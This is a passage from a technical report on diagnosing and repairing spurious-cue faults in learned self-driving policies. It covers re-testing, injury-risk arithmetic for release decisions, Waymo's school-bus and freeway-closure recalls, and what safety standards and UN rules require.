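When the data contain a false cue, an alternative to adding counterexamples is to train the policy to focus on other parts of the image. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, used an eye tracker to record where people looked while they drove or played video games. Software turned each person's gaze into a mask $g$ that is brightest where they were looking. Training then minimises:

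$$L = L_{\text{BC}} + \lambda\, \lVert m - g \rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual imitation error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, compares the mask with $m$, a map of the network's internal activity. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the eye tracker with a vision-language model that picks out the objects relevant to the recorded action. Training then penalises internal activity elsewhere in the image.

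GABRIL's tests used a planted false cue only in Atari games, where the screen showed the player's previous action. On average across 15 games, GABRIL scored 27.1% higher than plain imitation, while the next best method of the same type scored 12.8% higher. In CARLA, where the tests had no planted cue, GABRIL improved driving by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones.

Gong and colleagues planted a cue in CARLA by adding icons to the top of each image that showed the car's previous braking, steering and throttle. With the icons, AutoFocus-IL had a driving score of 44.7 on familiar routes and 26.8 on new ones, the best of the methods they compared. Without them, it scored 62.4 and 30.2, against 47.8 and 12.2 for plain imitation. Its score on familiar routes was almost 18 points lower with the icons, which suggests that it still relied on them.

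Neither method would correct a planner's reliance on its speed input, because both act only on images. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also say that GABRIL does not address the copycat problem, in which a policy infers the previous action from a series of observations and repeats it. The masks can also create a new fault. AutoFocus-IL chooses the important objects once for each segment of a recording, so it may leave out a pedestrian who enters the crosswalk later in the segment, and training would then discourage the policy from responding to them.

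### How a repair can fail

Removing a policy's reliance on one false cue can expose its reliance on another. Suppose a policy adds up the evidence for braking and brakes if the total is positive. A pedestrian in the road adds 1. A crosswalk adds 1.5, and its absence subtracts 1.5. The car's own motion adds 1.2 if it is already slowing down and subtracts 1.2 if it is not. For a pedestrian on a crosswalk and a car at a steady speed, the total is 1 + 1.5 − 1.2 = 1.3, so the car brakes. If a repair removes only the reliance on crosswalks, the total becomes 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the car doesn't brake, because the crosswalk no longer offsets the false cue from the car's own motion.

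*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses this effect in a simple mathematical model and reports the same pattern in image classifiers. In the model, removing more false cues never lowers accuracy on the worst-affected group of images, but it can lower accuracy on others. Bad edits can also ruin a repair. If an edit meant to remove a crosswalk also erases the pedestrian, but the image is still labelled "brake", the policy learns to brake for something else. In one of Alavi's simulations with otherwise perfect data, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy on the worst-affected group to zero.

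Some false cues also help the policy. The planner in *LEAD* tended to steer straight towards the next marker on its route, even if an obstacle was in the way. Nguyen and colleagues changed how it used the markers, which raised its score on the long routes from 34.1 to 42.1. But the planner then strayed from the route more often, because it no longer steered sharply back towards a marker after a mistake.

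A repair can also prevent collisions just by making the car too cautious. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), removing the term that rewards progress reduced collisions, even per kilometre, but route completion fell by 17.6 percentage points and average speed dropped from 2.43 to 1.64 metres per second. *ConsistencyPlanner* (2026) reports a similar problem in a planner that had better collision and off-road rates but was too hesitant at intersections.

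Finally, a repair may improve the heatmap without improving the driving. A version of AutoFocus-IL that made its masks from single frames scored 49.8 on familiar routes, against 47.8 for plain imitation, which is well within the margin of error. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), training on experts' annotations made heatmaps sharper and better placed, but accuracy stayed about the same. In *Divisive Decisions* (2025), training heatmaps to match human annotations gave no improvement on familiar images and helped on only one of the tests with new kinds of images.

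### Re-testing the repaired policy

Before starting the repair, the engineer should choose the tests and the results that would count as a pass, and keep the test scenes out of the new training data. The re-test has four parts:

1. **The original failure.** Run it several times in closed loop. Run it also with a control policy that had the same amount of extra training on ordinary scenes. If the control passes too, the extra training alone may have fixed the fault.
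2. **Fresh variants.** Change the place, speed, weather and type of road user. Include the hazard without the false cue, and the cue without the hazard.
3. **Ordinary driving.** Compare the old and new policies scene by scene, and measure progress and unnecessary stops as well as collisions.
4. **The explanation.** Repeat the edit or deletion that first revealed the fault. The false cue should no longer change the plan, and the real hazard should. Then search for other false cues.

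A few successful runs are weak evidence that a repair worked. If the car passes ten independent variants, its true failure rate on such scenes could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit below 5% would take about 60 passes without a failure.

An engineer should compare the old and repaired policies scene by scene on ordinary driving, because an average can hide new faults. When Xu and colleagues trained three planners on a full pool of synthetic data, all three average scores rose, but 32%, 45% or 51% of scenes got worse, depending on the planner. With only the most valuable quarter of the data, 12% to 13% got worse. These figures include very small drops, so the engineer should count severe ones separately. Retraining the old policy on its original data would also show how many scenes get worse by chance.

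The explanation test should edit the scene rather than use a map that the repair itself optimised, such as GABRIL's activity map, because editing is a more independent check. If the policy passes the driving tests but the false cue still changes its plan, the repair has probably corrected its behaviour in the tested scenes without removing its dependence on the cue. If the cue no longer changes the plan but the car still hits the pedestrian, the cue was not the only cause, and the engineer has to re-examine the inputs, the data and the objective.

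## Weighing the findings in a release decision

A policy that passes its re-tests after a repair probably still has other faults, including some that nobody has found. To decide whether to release it, a company needs to know its confirmed and suspected faults, how often each would cause harm on the planned routes, how severe that harm would be, and how much the search has missed.

### From a fault to a rate of injuries

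For a confirmed fault, the expected number of serious injuries per million miles is the product of four quantities:

$$R = e \cdot p \cdot q \cdot s$$

Here $e$ is how many times per million miles the car meets the condition, $p$ is the chance that the policy then fails, $q$ is the chance that the failure leads to a collision despite emergency braking and other safeguards, and $s$ is the share of those collisions that seriously injure someone.

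An explanation can help an engineer define the condition, but it doesn't provide any of these numbers. The engineer can estimate $e$ by counting how often the condition occurs in recorded drives, and $p$ from closed-loop tests on variants that resemble real traffic. They can estimate $q$ by running the safeguards on the same failures, and $s$ from injury data for similar collisions.

A hypothetical company will accept at most 0.02 serious injuries per million miles from any one fault. Its driving policy has two confirmed faults. It often fails to brake for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, and it sometimes stops for no reason in an empty lane, where another car could hit it from behind.

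| Fault and option | $e$ | $p$ | $q$ | $s$ | Serious injuries per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden pedestrian, release unchanged | 20 | 30% | 10% | 25% | 0.15 |
| Hidden pedestrian, avoid streets with kerbside parking | 1 | 30% | 10% | 25% | 0.0075 |
| Hidden pedestrian, release after repair | 20 | 3% | 10% | 25% | 0.015 |
| Needless stop, release unchanged | 2,500 | 20% | 0.02% | 1% | 0.001 |

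The policy stops needlessly 500 times per million miles and misses a hidden pedestrian six times, but missing a pedestrian is 150 times as harmful as a needless stop. The company could release the policy with the needless stops, although passengers might complain. The hidden-pedestrian fault is more than seven times over the limit, so the company has to repair it or keep the cars away from streets with kerbside parking. It could also open a restricted service while engineers repair the fault.

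These conclusions depend heavily on how well the safeguards work. If emergency braking prevents 50% of the collisions instead of 90%, the restricted service would cause 0.0375 serious injuries per million miles, which is over the limit. The lower rate is plausible because a van that hides a pedestrian from the planner's cameras may also hide them from the emergency system. An engineer can't assume the safeguards would do as well here as they did in the cyclist case, where they stopped the car.

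The repair also needs more evidence than the table suggests. With the other values fixed, the repaired policy must fail less than 4% of the time. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 74 independent test runs without a failure. A policy that fails 3% of the time meets this requirement, but would pass all 74 runs only about one time in ten. The engineers would need a better repair, or a much larger test that allows a few failures. The company also needs a limit for all faults together, since 20 faults at 0.015 each would add up to 0.3.

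### Estimating what remains unfound

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Engineers can adapt this method if two teams search the same policy independently. If the first team confirms $n_1$ faults, the second confirms $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is:

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

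Suppose a team using explanations confirms 12 faults and a team using simulation confirms 15, with 6 in common. Multiplying 12 by 15 and dividing by 6 gives an estimate of 30 faults in total. The teams have found 21, so about nine remain. This calculation relies on the two searches being independent, but a fault that is hard to find with one method is often hard to find with the other, so nine is probably too low.

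Engineers can also use failures from randomly chosen test drives to estimate the chance that the next failure will have a new cause. They sort the failures by cause, count the causes that appear exactly once, and divide that count by the total number of failures. With 50 failures and eight causes that appear once, the estimate is 16%. Explanations can help with the sorting, although a wrong diagnosis would distort the estimate. They can't replace the random drives, because engineers who use explanations choose where to look, and the faults they find are not a random sample.

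### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

Two faults in Waymo's driverless taxis show how such problems have been discovered after release. The first involved school buses. In Texas, drivers must not pass a school bus while its red lights are flashing for children to get on or off.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo reports that its cars would slow or stop for a bus, then set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo had already designed the system not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses, but the cars began setting off early only after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. As a result of that change, the system sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the way of the bus and should move on.

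Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the behaviour. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and decided in December to issue a recall. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

The public learned from news reports and a school district that Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station broadcast video of one incident in September, and that a media report led NHTSA to open its investigation. Austin's school district documented 19 cases, including one in which a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

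Correcting this cause did not stop the violations. According to a preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The same failure can therefore have a cause outside the driving software.

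In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### Closed lanes on freeways

The second fault led to repeated restrictions and repairs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put measures in place to improve how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

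According to the filing, the car wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The car needs better perception if it didn't recognise the zone, and different priorities if it did but entered anyway. Waymo's update addressed both faults and also made the car slow down when it might be in a construction zone. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

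The problem returned in the autumn. TecnoAndroid's article *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports eight events involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one, three cars entered an active construction zone. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that, the next day, another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

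California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles noted that the latest incidents came after corrective action for similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued freeway tests with people behind the wheel. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on the repair when it filed a new recall for closed lanes on 19 November.

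Neither of the two detailed recall filings mentions explanation methods. They describe causes inside the software, so Waymo's engineers had some way to trace its decisions, but that could have been an ordinary log of intermediate results. The filings also don't state how much of the behaviour came from a learned policy and how much from hand-written rules. Public evidence therefore does not show whether explanations helped find either fault, or whether engineers had tried them and missed the faults.

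A third case shows how a company can restrict operation before it has a full repair. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit and did not stop. Waymo tightened its weather-related restrictions and changed its maps that day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a car on a faster road may detect water it might not be able to cross and slow down without stopping. A test that checked only whether the system detected the water would not have revealed this defect.

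### Scenario search and supervised miles

Companies can look for faults without explaining anything. In scenario search, software looks for dangerous situations in a simulator:

1. An engineer defines a type of scene with adjustable settings, such as the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment they step out.
2. The policy drives through one version of the scene in closed loop.
3. The software records how close the car came to the pedestrian.
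4. It chooses new settings that are likely to bring the car closer, and repeats the test until it finds a collision or runs out of time.

If $\theta$ stands for the settings and $d(t;\theta)$ for the distance to the pedestrian at time $t$, the search looks for:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \min_t\ d(t;\theta)$$

Searching a simulator for collisions needs no access to the policy's internals, and each collision found is already a closed-loop failure, at least in the simulator. An edited scene or a suspicious internal feature needs a further test to show that it leads to such a failure. But the search covers only the settings that the engineer made adjustable. It also doesn't identify the cause of a collision, and some collisions may have been unavoidable for any driver. Because the search targets the worst cases, the share of its tests that end in a collision is not the failure rate on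 the road. To estimate that rate, the engineer has to weight each version of the scene by how often it occurs in real traffic.

Supervised road tests measure the rate directly, with a safety driver ready to take over. They also include situations that nobody thought to simulate, but they take a long time to reveal rare faults. If failures occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the distance needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is:

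$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

The school-bus fault shows roughly how much test driving it can take to see a rare failure. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, according to NHTSA figures reported by NPR, and received the 12 citations within about seven weeks, or about one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a test programme would need about 3.6 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That would take 100 cars almost a year at 100 miles a day each. Waymo began replacing the faulty release after 11 weeks.

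The true failure rate was higher, because police don't cite every violation. Test drives near schools at the right times would also meet far more buses, so targeted testing is much more efficient if someone already suspects a problem with school buses. Explanations could raise that suspicion, since an engineer who finds that a policy responds strangely to one type of vehicle can focus on it in both simulation and test drives.

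No published study appears to have compared how many real faults explanation-based diagnosis and scenario search find on the same budget. The closest comparisons cover narrower tasks and give little evidence that explanations have an advantage. An ensemble of steering networks predicted failures better than ThirdEye's heatmaps did, and a simple count of collisions with pedestrians ranked six planners about as well as the best measure based on edited scenes.

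A fair trial would give separate teams the same policies, computing time and working hours. Some policies should have planted faults and others only faults acquired in training, because planted faults may suit one method. The organisers would confirm each reported fault in closed-loop tests and weight it by its expected harm, so a team could not win by reporting many trivial faults. A third team could combine the methods by using explanations to choose the scenes for its simulator search. This is closer to how a company would probably use explanations, and it might find more faults than either method alone.

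### What the standards and rules ask for

Standards for automated driving increasingly rely on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. A safety case presents a claim, such as "the car yields to pedestrians who step out between parked vehicles", with the evidence for it and the reasons that evidence is sufficient.

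ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from a system's inadequate abilities even when nothing has broken, such as a planner driving into closed lanes. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) write that the standard requires a numerical acceptance criterion or validation target for each hazard. They add that a company can apply this requirement to AI, but that the standard does not define the criteria.

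*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project. It does not set detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk because, according to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly. Its chapters cover kinds of evidence, numerical targets, safety analysis, and repeated checks of the argument after release. None of the headings in its contents list concerns explanations of a learned policy, and it states that it does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. A developer could include explanations in the argument, but would have to justify their relevance.

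UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is also built around a safety case. It does not set a pass mark for safety or prescribe a technology, so developers have to show that their evidence supports their claims.

The United Nations rules are newer. A UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They consist of a UN Regulation, under which countries approve vehicles and recognise one another's approvals, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it as draft Regulation No. 185, and it will count as adopted unless enough of them object within six months.

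The rules require an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible and that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. After release, they must show how the system performs. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulation, track tests and real-world tests as required parts of validation. According to meeting records published by GlobalAutoRegs, the working group's co-chair from Japan explained that the drafts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on pass/fail tests. European Union rules for fully automated vehicles set performance requirements and tests, and also require manufacturers to document that there is no unreasonable risk.

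None of these accounts of the UN and EU rules lists explanations of a learned policy as a requirement. They focus on how the vehicle performs and how the manufacturer manages risk, so a company could apparently make its case with tests and monitoring alone.

The choice of benchmark may matter more. The UN rules require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). That is stricter than a comparison with drivers in general. Five other vehicles passed the Austin school bus during the stop in January 2026, so the Waymo car did no worse than much of the traffic around it, but a competent and careful driver would have waited. Before deciding on the 2025 recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses. That rate helps in judging the added risk,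 but it doesn't show that the behaviour is acceptable.

### Explanations as safety evidence

Kuznietsov and colleagues consider explanations essential for safe and trustworthy AI in driving. They argue that developers need to understand a system to debug it, and regulators need to understand it to audit and certify it. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* argues that explanations, usually meant to increase public trust, can also contribute to safety analysis.

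Tests cover a limited number of scenes, so a safety case has to give some reason why the results should hold in others. For example, a policy might brake in all 74 tests with a hidden pedestrian, but every test used a white van. If editing the scenes shows that the pedestrian changes the plan and the van's colour does not, the engineer has a reason to expect similar results with blue vans. If the colour does matter, the 74 passes are much weaker evidence than they seemed. Unlike a benchmark score, which can be high even for a policy that is blind to traffic, explanations can show which details the tests need to vary.

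The objections are serious. An explanation may be unfaithful, and even a faithful one doesn't provide the failure rate that ISO 21448's numerical criteria call for. If a regulator gave credit for sensible heatmaps, companies would also have an incentive to make their explanations look good, and might do so without making their cars safer. Training on human annotations has already produced neater heatmaps without better accuracy.

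Evidence from explanations can also go out of date with the next software release. *Safety Implications* points out that retraining a network on the same data can give different results, so an engineer who has shown that one version responds correctly to pedestrians has to repeat the work for the next. The school-bus fault shows a similar risk, even if no learned policy caused it, because a change to prediction altered how an older feature behaved. Test results can go out of date too, but companies can usually rerun automated tests more cheaply than people can re-examine explanations.

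These objections matter much less when an explanation reveals a fault than when a company offers the explanation as proof of safety. If a heatmap or an edited scene leads an engineer to suspect a fault, a closed-loop test can confirm it, and it no longer matters whether the explanation was faithful. But no single drive can confirm that a policy has no hidden faults. If a company cites a search that found no faults as evidence of safety, it should therefore have to show how often the same method finds deliberately planted faults.

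For the hidden pedestrian, the safety case could state the 4% limit on the failure rate, support it with closed-loop tests, and use edited scenes to justify the choice of test conditions. It would also name the software version and give the method's results on planted faults. If the method found only six out of ten of these, reviewers should assume that it could easily miss a fault of the same kind and report none.
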